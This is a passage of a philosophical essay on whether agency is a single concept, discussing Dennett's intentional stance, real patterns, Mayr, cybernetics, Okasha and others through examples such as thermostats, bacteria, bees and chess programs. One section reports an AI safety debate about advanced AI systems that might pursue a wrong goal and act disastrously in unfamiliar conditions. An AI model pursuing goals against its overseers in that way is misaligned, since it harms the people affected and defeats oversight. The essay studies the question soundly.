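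The stance comes with rules about which beliefs and desires to attribute. By default, a predictor assumes that a system believes the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests, and that it wants what is good for it. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie or a trick of the light, and so does a self-destructive desire. Without these rules, a predictor could explain away any failed prediction by inventing a strange belief.

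### Whether prediction is enough

People use the intentional stance on one another all the time, and Dennett points out that it also works on mammals, fish and even clams. He says that gardeners in places with late spring storms should plant apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground, but that one can trick it into taking another. Dennett admits that these examples include some serious attributions, some useful metaphors and some outright frauds. He declines to separate the systems that really have beliefs and desires from those we merely treat as if they had them, because he expects the sorting either to go on forever or to end in an arbitrary ruling.

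Dennett proposes that a true believer is simply "a system whose behavior is reliably predictable via the intentional strategy". Having a particular belief means being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Dennett writes mainly about belief, but the intentional strategy attributes beliefs and desires together, so the same holds for goals. The woman really wants her key because the interpretation that best predicts her behavior, in detail and over a long period, includes that desire.

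This definition seems to let in everything. A lectern, for example, might believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and want to stay there, in which case it will stay put, as lecterns do. Dennett replies that the stance gives us no predictive power in this case. We already knew that the lectern would not move, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match. (Mathematical versions of the intentional stance try to make this requirement exact.)

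But if predictive power is what counts, it seems to matter who is predicting. A householder may find it useful to say that the thermostat wants the room warmer, but an engineer who understands the device has no need to. Dennett credits Robert Nozick with raising this point about people. Suppose Martians are so good at physics that they can predict the stock market particle by particle. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, just as the engineer does not need to attribute wants to the thermostat. People would then seem to have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of observers who lack the Martians' ability in physics.

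Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they can predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials, but they don't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. To see that, they would have to group all those movements together as ways of ordering the shares. In another example, a human observer overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home and that she wants him to pick up some wine. The observer predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and would find the human's success baffling. So people can choose whether to adopt the stance,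 but how well it works is an objective matter.

The Martian argument gives good reason to think that talk of beliefs and desires picks out an objective pattern, but the definition claims more than that. Searle could accept that the pattern is objective and still say that real desires produce it in people, while something else produces it in a thermostat. Dennett rejects any further requirement mostly because he thinks nobody could state one without being arbitrary, and imagined machines that look up every reply in a table seriously challenge that view.

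### Why a pattern is not a fiction

Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity. One critic objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, while Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) responds by explaining what it takes for a pattern to be real.

His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars. A computer then adds noise by changing some of the dots at random. Transmitting the picture dot by dot always takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Ten bits are enough to number any dot, so the exceptions take about ninety bits, and the rule adds a little more. The difference shrinks as the noise grows. With a quarter of the dots changed, even an efficient code needs about 730 bits. Once each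 dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the rule no longer shortens the description and the bars are gone, even though the same program printed the picture.

On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data in full, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A short name for a picture doesn't count as such a description, because a system that named every possible picture of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long. In a later account in the same tradition, Suñé and Martínez derive a criterion for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another.

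Dennett uses John Conway's Game of Life to explain how we get from dots to goals. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. This rule is the whole physics of the game's world, and anyone who applies it can predict that world's future perfectly. Yet some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" of five cells moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy it. In principle, one can build a computer that plays chess out of such parts. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine with such a computer inside it would take up about ten trillion cells.

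An observer can predict this chess player from all three stances. The physical stance requires applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. The design stance requires following the computer's symbols and internal states. The intentional stance requires only working out white's best move, which a person can do without a machine. This last method is the riskiest, since the program may play badly, or stray debris may drift in and break the computer. But it takes far less work, and Dennett thinks the difference is just as large when we predict people. We know that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them, and nobody could work this out by tracing light into the eye and signals along the nerves.

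This is why Dennett calls himself a mild realist about beliefs and desires. Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

Compression alone can't be enough for having a goal, however. A planet's orbit can be described very briefly without mentioning desires. The compression has to come from a description in terms of beliefs and desires, and that description should compress better than the alternatives. The chess player in the Game of Life easily meets this condition. A thermostat hardly does, because "it switches the heating on below twenty degrees" is about as short as "it wants the room at twenty degrees" and just as informative.

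### From the thermostat to the person

Dennett calls the thermostat an extreme case. He first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and then removes most of their content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or boilers. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. At most, we can say it "believes" that something is too much one way or the other.

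Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, and an ear so that someone can tell it that the room is cold. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the windows for draughts. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to a train without rebuilding it, and leaves fewer ways to interpret its inner states. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett sees "no magic moment" in the progression from the simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world, and he places people further along the same progression.

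Dennett thinks that an inner state counts as a representation because of what it does in regulating the behaviour of a system that we can already predict from the intentional stance. This reverses the usual order of explanation, in which we look for inner representations first and credit a system with beliefs only if it has them. He also thinks that a goal's origin doesn't matter, so a thermostat's goal is not in a separate class just because a householder set the temperature to twenty.

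The chess program suggests that the scale has more than one dimension. The intentional stance is extremely useful for predicting the program's moves, far more so than for predicting what a clam does, which puts the program close to a person. But its states have very little connection with the world and would serve equally well in any other activity with the structure of chess, which puts it closer to a thermostat.

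### Borderline cases and clear ones

If having goals is a matter of degree, it may be pointless to ask whether a clam really wants to keep its shell closed once we know how far that description helps us predict its behavior. Humans can also be borderline cases. When someone holds contradictory beliefs or deceives himself, the rules of the intentional stance do not clearly settle what he believes. Dennett compares this to drawing the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. He concludes that there is no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires the person has, though it is an objective fact that the pattern has broken down.

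In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella in slightly different ways. Both predict her well but make different mistakes. Brown may even predict that she will take her own life while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown was right on that occasion, but Jones may have been right on others, and neither may do better overall. Dennett thinks that both patterns could then be equally real, with nothing deeper to decide between them. A natural objection is that Ella must have made up her mind at some point. Dennett grants that the details of her last moments would favour Brown, but says that anyone who goes into such detail has left the intentional stance for a lower one.

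Even without a sharp line, some attributions of goals can be wrong. Okasha thinks that Dennett may well be right that no hard line separates real from as-if intentionality, since most biological attributes come in degrees. He adds that a distinction with borderline cases can still have clear cases on either side. One of his clear cases is the *Portia* spider, which makes long detours to reach its prey, even when it loses sight of the prey on the way. The spider seems to study the terrain and plan a route before it sets out, but experiments have shown that it follows a simple rule, choosing its direction at each moment by whether it can see horizontal lines. Anyone who credited it with a plan would misunderstand how it hunts, and would presumably mispredict its path wherever the lines led away from the best route. So Dennett, too, has grounds for denying that the spider plans.

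### If nobody has goals

Doubts about a sharp line can also lead to the conclusion that nobody has goals. David McFarland, the ethologist who thought natural selection had left people deluded about their own goals, agreed with Dennett in rejecting the idea that the woman has real desires and the bee only imitations of them. But he concluded that neither has any. Okasha compares him to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who regards beliefs and desires as part of a mistaken theory that neuroscience will replace.

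This conclusion is reasonable if a desire has to be an inner item that neuroscience could identify, and neuroscience finds none. Dennett denies that a desire has to be such an item. In his reply to Churchland, he accepts that neuroscience might one day discover a better way of describing people. But a description of every neuron would be cumbersome and might be hardly shorter than the complete list of details, so for most purposes people would be foolish to switch to it. The same reply works against McFarland. If we are under a delusion, it lets us predict what other people will do, day after day. A false theory can be useful, so this doesn't prove that desires cause behaviour in the way we imagine, but McFarland does have to explain why the predictions succeed.

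### Agency as something reason requires

Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, offer another way to avoid choosing between fact and fiction. They develop Kant's "as if" into an account of how organisms behave. They call an explanation "agential" if it cites an organism's purpose, and they ask whether such explanations describe something that exists in the world, as an explanation by gravity does. They also ask whether we could replace them, without loss, with explanations that mention no purposes.

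Many evolutionary biologists would say that agential explanations are replaceable shorthand for natural selection and do not describe anything real. Others, including the philosopher Denis Walsh as well as Moreno and Mossio, take purposes to be real and irreplaceable. Desmond and Huneman argue that purposes are not real features of the world but that we still cannot do without them.

Desmond and Huneman's argument that we need agential explanations starts with bacteria that swim towards sugar. To explain this behaviour, it may be enough to describe the mechanism and add that bacteria with it left more descendants. It is harder to explain an organism that responds well to conditions none of its ancestors ever met. If selection shaped the organism for the old conditions, its success in the new ones looks like luck, unless we say that it was pursuing a purpose. A defender of selection can answer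 that selection favoured flexibility itself, and that the "new" conditions are a variation on the old ones. Desmond and Huneman accept this as a serious reply, and leave open whether selection alone can explain such success.

Desmond and Huneman use Kant to explain why we can't do without purposes. The laws of physics allow the parts of an eye to be arranged in countless ways, and hardly any of these would let it see. The actual arrangement looks like an accident if we consider only the laws, and it makes sense only when we think of the eye as being for sight. Desmond and Huneman hold that any finite mind would have to think this way, even one with the computing power of the largest supercomputer. This is where they differ from Dennett. They say that a complete causal account could replace the concept of agency if that concept were only a tool for prediction, but that it would let us predict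 without understanding. Dennett also thinks that the Martians' predictions leave something out, but he thinks what they miss is in people's behaviour, not in the nature of reason.

Desmond and Huneman make a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They conclude that no scientific progress could ever make agential explanations unnecessary, but their survey shows only that no attempt to replace such explanations has clearly succeeded so far. The rest of their argument depends on Kant's theory of reason, which many readers will not accept. They also assume that the people giving the explanations are rational agents, so their approach suits the bacterium better than the woman with the key.

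### Prediction in new conditions

In 2021 a writer using the name jbkjr published an essay on Dennett's view and its use in AI safety. The writer recommends asking how well we can predict an AI system by treating it as an agent, instead of asking whether it "really is" one. jbkjr goes beyond Dennett by suggesting that a system stops looking like an agent to someone who fully understands its workings. Dennett thinks that Martians who fully understood our workings would still be missing something.

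Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, agreed with most of the essay but objected that it leaves a gap. People who worry about advanced AI expect that a system might one day do something disastrous that it has never done before, usually because it will be an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" only means that we can reliably predict the system from the intentional stance, we have checked this only in the conditions observed so far, none of which included a disaster. We would need a reason to expect the predictions to hold in completely different conditions. Shah concluded that an argument about such risks needs something more, such as facts about the system's mechanism or the kinds of behaviour its training tends to produce.

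The difficulty also arises for people. We expect the woman to search her car next, and we would ordinarily say she will do so because she wants her key. But if her wanting the key consists in the success of predictions like this one, it can't also explain why they succeed.

Dennett distinguishes how the intentional stance works from why it works, and he gives two answers to why. The easy answer is that evolution designed people to believe and want what they should, which he calls true but uninformative. The hard answer would describe the machinery in the brain, which he says nobody knows yet. He also insists that beliefs have testable effects. His example in *Real Patterns* is a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". It would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning would matter more than changing its typeface. This is a good reason to count beliefs as causes,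 but it doesn't show how far the pattern extends beyond the cases tested.

One reply to Shah in the same discussion proposed defining agency so that a system counts as an agent only if our model of its beliefs and desires still predicts its behaviour correctly in unfamiliar situations. The reply concedes that to build such a model we would have to follow the real causes of the system's behaviour as closely as possible and make assumptions about its inner design. Agency is still predictability on this view, but the system's mechanism is now the reason to expect it to remain predictable. The essay had already partly conceded this by calling knowledge of the mechanism the best guide to behaviour in new conditions.

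Another commenter gave up more of Dennett's position, treating predictability as only one part of what people mean by agency. The other part is that the system has internal goals, can model what would happen if it acted differently, and acts on the results. The commenter's example was a metal ball that seems to move purposefully because a magnet controls it. We might predict the ball very well from the intentional stance, but it is not an agent on its own. Dennett could answer without looking inside the ball. If someone takes the magnet away, the ball stops behaving like an agent, so the system we were predicting included the magnet and whoever was moving it.

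## The argument for one concept of agency

Dennett thinks the same kind of description fits the thermostat and the woman looking for her key. Searle and Jonas think something important separates them. Both claims could be true if agency is one concept and a person and a thermostat fall under it for different reasons. The four-step argument for this position is reconstructed from several authors' claims. None of them states it in this form, and some would reject its conclusion.

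1. The division between actual and as-if agents runs together three contrasts: between literal and metaphorical descriptions, between a system's own goals and derived ones, and between goals that something inside the system represents and goals that nothing inside it represents.
2. One description fits systems on both sides of the division. Across a range of conditions, the system's behaviour varies as a goal and the available information call for, and saying so explains something.
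3. Actual and as-if agents differ in the realiser of this dependence, which is the mechanism or history that makes the behaviour vary in this way.
4. So "actual" names a kind of realiser and not a second concept of agency.

### Three contrasts in one division

Someone who calls a system an as-if agent may mean that its "goal" is only a figure of speech, that somebody else gave it the goal, or that nothing inside it represents the goal. The first claim depends partly on what words like "goal" mean. The second depends on how the system is related to its designers and users, and the third on what is inside the system. Each claim is true of a different set of the five cases.

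| System | Does it literally have the goal? | Is the goal its own? | Does anything inside it stand for the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, if a goal is just a state that feedback maintains | No, a householder chose it | Yes, in a minimal way: the set point |
| Bacterium seeking oxygen | Yes, if a goal is just the end that its movements tend towards | Yes, in that nobody gave it the goal | Doubtful |
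| Honeybee eating eggs | Probably not: the sentence is shorthand for past selection | Nobody gave it the goal, but the goal may be the colony's | Very probably not |
| Chess program | Yes, if ranking outcomes and acting on the ranking is enough | Disputed, because programmers decided what counts as winning | Yes: the scores it gives to positions |
| Woman looking for her key | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether something literally has a goal depends on what "goal" means. If the goal must be the thing's own, the bacterium has one, as the woman does, but the thermostat does not. If the goal must be represented, the thermostat and the chess program have one, as she does, but the bacterium probably does not. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, calls "goal-directed" a strictly descriptive term, and in that sense the bacterium literally has a goal. He avoids "purpose" and "intention" when writing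 about animals and plants because those words raise questions about psychology.

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, come closest to accepting this step, although they do not list the same three contrasts. They complain that people use "teleological" to suggest that a thing is alive, that it has intentions, or that it doesn't work mechanically, and sometimes all three, although none implies the others. They also point out that two-way choices hide the standard of the person who offers them. For example, a New Yorker would call Peekskill the country and an Alaskan would call Fairbanks a big city, though the two have about the same population.

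A defender of the division can reply that an actual agent is a system with a "yes" in every column. This definition is possible, but it groups the thermostat, the bacterium and the bee together only because each lacks something. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) admitted the same weakness in their own classification of behaviour. Each of their two-way divisions picked out one interesting feature and left "an amorphous remainder". So the table gives us reason to doubt that "as-if agent" is an informative category, but not that "actual agent" is.

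### One description and many realisers

According to the common description, an agent's behaviour must depend on circumstances, so a stone that happens to land in a bucket does not qualify. The behaviour must also fit the information the system has, even if that information is wrong. A thermostat with a candle burning beneath it will leave a cold room cold, and the woman will search her coat if she believes the key is there, even if it is under the sofa. The goal must also help to explain what the system does, which rules out Dennett's lectern, which "wants" to stay where it is.

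Several authors accept a description close to this one. Fulda identifies purposiveness with reaching an end flexibly under varied conditions, and Dennett expects an agent to do what its beliefs and desires make rational. Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the system reaches a definite relation to another object or event. But one can accept the description without accepting the conclusion. Fulda, for example, calls a system an agent only if its goals are intrinsic.

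The realisers vary widely. In the thermostat, a feedback loop makes the behaviour depend on the temperature. In the chess program, a calculation of future positions makes the moves depend on what would win. In the woman, a desire and a belief play a comparable role. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that one analysis of behaviour applies to both machines and organisms, but that their inner workings differ deeply. They compared the eye with the television receiver of their day, which scanned an image one point at a time, at about 20 million points a second, like a retina with a single cone. The human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods, which work at the same time.

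Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if things can have it through quite different mechanisms. McShea and Babcock think goal-directedness is multiply realisable, since a homing torpedo is mostly metal and electronics while a brain is mostly water and organic matter. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) attributes a similar view to the philosopher Christian List, who holds that agency is realisable in biological, social and electronic "hardware". The paper also describes enactivists, who ground agency in the biological organisation of living systems. They would reject List's view because they regard a living body as part of what agency is.

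The honeybee is a difficult case for this step. A bacterium continually adjusts its movements to the surrounding oxygen. A bee that eats a worker's egg gets no comparable signal about whether this helps more of the queen's offspring survive, and it would presumably keep eating eggs even if it didn't help. Only selection over many generations would change the behaviour. The realiser is therefore partly a mechanism in the individual bee and partly the history of its lineage. Someone who thinks the whole dependence must be present in the individual should exclude the bee, even if they include the bacterium.

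The conclusion also requires that differences between realisers do not change what people use the concept of agency to infer, and the other steps do not establish this. Two things can fit one description and still require two concepts if what makes them fit it also makes a large difference to everything else about them. A decoy and a duck both look like ducks and float, but a decoy is not alive, so we do not count it as a kind of duck. Whether the premise about agency is true may depend on what we think unites the cases, and there are at least five proposals.

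### A genus with two species

Okasha reports that Mayr called most animal behaviour teleonomic and reserved "purposive" for behaviour in which an animal has a mental representation of a goal and acts to reach it. Mayr thought purposive behaviour was common among mammals and birds as well as people. He described both as goal-directed, so they are two kinds within a single category.

Mayr called a process teleonomic if a program makes it goal-directed. He defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. The program exists before the process starts, so the future does not have to cause anything. Some programs are closed, with all their instructions in the DNA, as in most insect instincts. Others are open, so experience can add to them. A gosling inherits a program for following its parent, but it learns which animal to follow soon after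 hatching. A river and a piece of hot iron cooling to room temperature also reach an end point, but Mayr thought these processes merely follow natural laws. He called them "teleomatic" and denied that they have goals.

This gives a clear reason to exclude rivers, which is difficult on many accounts. It works less well for machines. Mayr at first extended "teleonomic" to artefacts such as loaded dice, but by 1992 he had decided that artefacts are "only analogs" of goal-directed organisms. Yet in the same paper he says that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition, and that the biologist's programs are strictly equivalent to those of information theory. If so, it's hard to see why a chess program should be only an analogue.

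Nagel objected that we judge behaviour to be goal-directed without ever seeing a program. Okasha answers that this confuses how people recognise a thing with what makes it that thing. He thinks biology is a more serious problem for Mayr, because the genome is not a fixed store of instructions. Whether a gene is active often depends on conditions outside it. He suggests that the common feature might instead be an inner state, conscious or not, that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. That would explain why human purposes belong to the genus, since a conscious plan is a kind of representation. But a tadpole's development into a frog would belong only if its genes represent the adult frog, which is controversial, and the honeybee would probably not belong.

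Mayr would also have supported the larger argument only reluctantly. He thought the search for a single explanation of teleology had been "entirely futile", because people had applied the word to fundamentally different things. His genus covers both human plans and the swimming of bacteria, but he excluded adapted features such as the heart, and the idea that the universe as a whole is progressing towards something.

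### A core concept and its extensions

Woodfield (1976) offers a unified account of human, animal and machine teleology that starts from people rather than bacteria. As Okasha describes it, our core concept of goal-directedness involves wanting to achieve something, and a broader concept covers any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like a want. This explains why people are the clearest examples of agents, and why we so readily use psychological verbs to describe other things. The account also handles the thermostat sensibly, since the set point resembles a want in specifying a state that the device then brings about, but in little else.

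Nagel objected that some goal-directed processes contain nothing like a desire or a belief. He could see no useful sense in which a tadpole's genetic material resembles either one. Okasha agrees with him about the tadpole, but adds that Woodfield may still be right that biologists' talk of goals is partly modelled on human psychology. One could save Woodfield's analysis by denying that development has a goal, but this would exclude one of the standard examples of goal-directedness.

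*Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology* argues that the account uses "good" for two different concepts and so loses the unity it was supposed to provide. Woodfield explains teleological descriptions partly by reference to something good, but "good" means "desired" when he describes purposes and "beneficial" when he describes biological functions. Finding the key is good in that the woman wants to find it, while reaching oxygen is good in that it keeps the bacterium alive. These senses differ, since a person can easily want what does them no good or need what they do not want.

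Elisabeth Pacherie's *Agency* (2026) points out a more general problem with taking human intentional action as the model. Philosophers who do this find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler agency. They can explain what a bacterium lacks more easily than what it has that a pebble doesn't.

### A shared organisation

The cybernetic approach began with weapons research during the Second World War. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, the kind of correction that a thermostat makes.

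Rosenblueth and colleagues did not think that every machine is purposeful. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands are not moving towards any final state. A gun also serves a purpose, but someone can fire it at random. They counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful because signals from the target correct its course. They also classified purposeful systems by how well they predict. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

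Nagel later distinguished three views of goal-directedness. On the intentional view, it comes from an agent's intention to bring something about. On the program view, held by Mayr, it comes from an inner program. Nagel defended the system-property view, on which it comes from the way a system's parts work together. Such a system shows the same persistence and plasticity as Fulda's cheetah, which keeps chasing the gazelle whichever way it turns. One of Nagel's examples was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. He added a requirement so that a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl would not count as goal-directed.

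This approach covers the most cases of the five, but it does not include everything. The thermostat, the bacterium and the body qualify for the same reason, and an experimenter can check this by disturbing them. Critics doubt that the approach can pick out a single goal from behaviour. It also has trouble with human action, which seemed the easiest case. Okasha observes that people are often neither persistent nor plastic. They pursue an aim briefly and then do something else, or give up when their first attempt fails. The woman may check one pocket, remember that she is hungry and go to make a sandwich, but she was still looking for her key while she checked the pocket. Okasha concludes that human actions count as goal-directed because of what people have in mind, not because people behave like a system that regulates temperature.

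A defender could reply that the woman's behaviour does vary as her goals require, once we count all of them. McShea and Babcock describe someone who would rather not clear the pinecones from the front yard, feels that it should be done, stops for a snack, and eventually does it. This is a reasonable description of how people act, but an observer who is free to add a new want whenever someone changes course can make any behaviour look goal-directed.

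### Degrees and dimensions

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea place systems on a scale. They start from the idea that behaviour is goal-directed when a large structure, which they call a field, surrounds a smaller thing and directs it. For example, a dung beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line to keep other beetles from stealing it, and the pattern of polarised light in the sky keeps the beetle on course. When experimenters fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles lost their way. By this standard, even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, since gravity guides it to the bottom.

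Agency also requires that the field and the thing it directs both be inside the system. When a strong current carries a swimmer away from the shore, the movement has a direction but does not come from the swimmer. If the swimmer instead heads out to sea to get away from noisy children, the wish for quiet directs the muscles, and both are inside the swimmer. Babcock and McShea propose that agency increases with the number of levels of control inside a system and the number of separate control systems it has. A rock has almost no agency, a bacterium a little, a beetle considerably more and a human the most.

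This proposal has the advantage of giving at least a rough measure of agency, whereas Dennett only denies that there is a line. But it oddly implies that a hurricane has some agency, because its rotation directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it. It also implies that a bacterium wandering where there is no food has more agency than one moving towards food, because nothing outside directs the wandering bacterium, even though it will starve. Babcock and McShea accept both results and consider it a virtue of their view that more agency is not always better.

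The wandering bacterium is a problem for using their scale to argue for one concept of agency. Its movements do not vary in the way any goal would require, so it fits the common description worse than the bacterium that has found a trail of food, but it ranks higher on the scale. The scale measures how much of the control is internal, not how well a goal explains the behaviour. Their claims about goal-directedness support the argument better than their claims about agency.

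A theory can also rank systems in more than one respect. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea asks what would make an AI system an agent. He calls a system outcome-directed if we say it pursues something on the basis of its behaviour alone, and goal-directed if it really has inner representations of its goals. A system can be more of an agent by having better ways of representing goals and working out how to achieve them, or by having better ways to stop its goals from undermining one another. For example, a guest at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to keep the respect of friends. If the guest keeps switching between the two wishes, with no stable way of weighing them, the guest will probably satisfy neither.

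Shea points out that accounts based on behaviour already require some coherence, because an observer can find goals only where actions form a pattern. He thinks accounts based on inner representations should add coherence as a further requirement, since a system could represent many goals and act on them in a self-defeating order. He also expects the threat of incoherence to grow as the machinery for choosing actions becomes more complex, which would explain why people often act incoherently and thermostats never do.

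If agency has several dimensions, we no longer have to decide whether the chess program is more or less of an agent than the bacterium, because it may be ahead in one respect and behind in another. But we still need a reason to regard these as dimensions of one thing. One car can be both faster and redder than another, but we don't conclude that speed and redness are dimensions of a single property. Shea's reason is that both of his dimensions affect whether a system can achieve its goals at all.

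### Leaving "true" agency open

Simon McGregor developed a more cautious approach in papers from 2016 and 2017. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) quote his definition in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. A system is an as-if agent, relative to a theory of rational choice and certain assumptions about the system's cognitive make-up, if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions the theory would recommend. This leaves open whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions. McGregor and colleagues think that even if thermostats lack something important, a theory of the sense in which they behave like agents is worth having.

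People who disagree about the thermostat can all use this definition, which is an advantage in a debate where the parties often talk past each other. It also makes clear that a system is an agent relative to some standard of rationality, so the same device may be an agent by one standard but not by another. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has some interpretation of this general kind, though it may be trivial.

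The approach describes actual and as-if agents in the same terms but is neutral about what else actual agents have, so it supports only part of the argument. Someone could accept every theorem and still hold that actual agency is a separate concept, just as someone could have an exact theory of how a decoy resembles a duck and still distinguish the two.

### Whether only the name is shared

The main objection to this argument is that it yields a list rather than a single concept. If thermostats are agents because of feedback, bees because of selection and people because of their plans, then "agent" may just mean "feedback device, product of selection or planner". Philosophers often illustrate the problem with jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who has measured the density of a thousand pieces of jadeite has learned nothing about the density of nephrite.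 For a similar reason, Okasha doubts that goal-directed processes form a natural kind.

Jade also suggests a test. If agency is more than a shared name, some of what we learn from agents with one sort of realiser should hold for agents with another. These findings must also go beyond the definition of agency. False information can lead thermostats, bacteria and people astray, but this follows from the claim that their behaviour depends on the information they have, so it is no evidence that they have anything else in common.

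Rosenblueth and colleagues gave an example that does go further. They imagined a machine that steers towards a moving light and turns too far each time it corrects its course. Each overshoot produces a stronger correction in the opposite direction, so the swings grow until the machine misses the light. They then described patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. These patients show no obvious problem at rest, but when one lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it approaches the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

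In this case, engineers' knowledge of machines gave them a hypothesis about the human brain, although one is made of metal and the other of living tissue. Classing the two minerals together as "jade" never lets us use knowledge of one to form a hypothesis about the other. But the generalisation is about systems that correct their errors as they go, not agents as such. The same paper notes that a snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its course, so its strike can't go wrong in this way. The honeybee's egg-eating doesn't seem to involve such correction either. The example is good evidence for a unified concept of feedback control, which covers the thermostat and much of human movement but fewer systems than "agent" does.

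Another possible generalisation is that a system loses its direction when it is cut off from signals from its goal or guide. This is true of torpedoes, and the case of the beetles with covered eyes supports it. It does not seem true of the woman, who keeps looking for her key although no signal from it reaches her. McShea and Babcock would say that her guide is inside her head. Someone who sets out to post a letter may stop to talk to a neighbour or step off the pavement to avoid a dog, but the desire to post it persists and brings them back to the route. McShea and Babcock predict that a want will turn out to be a field in the brain, larger and longer-lasting than the mechanisms of thought and movement that it surrounds and directs.

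This is the right way to defend the unity of the concept, because it applies a principle drawn from beetles and embryos to a case where the principle could turn out to be false. That application is still only a conjecture. McShea and Babcock say that nothing known about the brain contradicts it but that it has no positive support, and they admit that wanting could be something entirely different. So the test has not yet produced a generalisation that clearly holds in all five cases and isn't already part of the definition.

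### Three conditions

The argument for one concept depends on three conditions, one of which is that attributions of goals must not be trivial. If having any preferred state were enough to have a goal, as López-Díaz and Gershenson warn, the shared description would fit everything, and we would learn nothing about the woman or the thermostat from the fact that it fits both.

Behaviour must also point to one goal, or at least rule out most of the alternatives. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), artificial agents that act to keep as many options open as possible can do as well as agents that maximise a reward, though their behaviour is more varied. Someone who looked only at the results might conclude that both want the reward. If behaviour fits several goals equally well, we can't say which one it varies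 with, and our description of the system's goal has no definite content until we look inside the system or at its history.

Finally, differences between realisers must not change what people use the concept to infer. When we learn that the woman wants her key, we expect her to stop searching if someone tells her it is at her sister's house, and to be relieved when she gets it back. We expect neither from a thermostat. The concept of agency can still be the same for both, since these expectations may come from our knowledge that she is a person. But if they are part of what we mean by calling her an agent, the thermostat falls under a different concept, even if the common description fits it well.

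## The view that agency is several concepts

Different fields use the word "agent" for different things. An economist means something that chooses consistently, and a philosopher of mind means something that acts on beliefs and desires. Okasha's work on agency in biology is a good starting point for the view that these are separate concepts. He asks why anyone would call an organism an agent and finds that people have different reasons, which call for different concepts.

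### Two reasons for calling an organism an agent

Some philosophers of biology mean it literally when they call organisms agents. They want to distinguish a whole organism not only from a rock but also from an organ, a species or an ecosystem, and they point out that organisms make choices, learn about their surroundings and act. Many of them also think that biologists have given genes too much credit and organisms too little. Others make the more modest claim that treating an organism as if it were an agent helps us understand how evolution has shaped its behaviour. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Okasha stresses that we should keep these claims separate.

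Either claim can be true without the other. The literal claim is about what an organism does now, so it would apply equally to a bacterium that chemists had built from scratch. The as-if claim would be no help with that bacterium, because talk of goals summarises a history of selection, and the bacterium's behaviour has none. For the honeybee, only the as-if claim holds, since it can be useful to say that she wants the queen's offspring to survive even though she wants nothing.

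### Four concepts of an agent

Okasha distinguishes four concepts of agency. On the minimal concept, an agent is anything that does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. He borrows Dretske's example of a rat's paw moving towards a lever, either because the rat moves it or because a scientist does. Only the first movement is something the rat does, because its immediate cause is inside the rat. Hearts and swimming bacteria are also agents in this sense, but a species is not, because "going extinct" is only what happens to it when its members die.

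Researchers in artificial intelligence use a stricter concept, in which an intelligent agent senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. The simplest kind reacts only to what it senses at that moment, while more advanced kinds learn, pursue goals or plan ahead. Thermostats and practically all organisms meet this definition, as do single cells within a body and the immune system.

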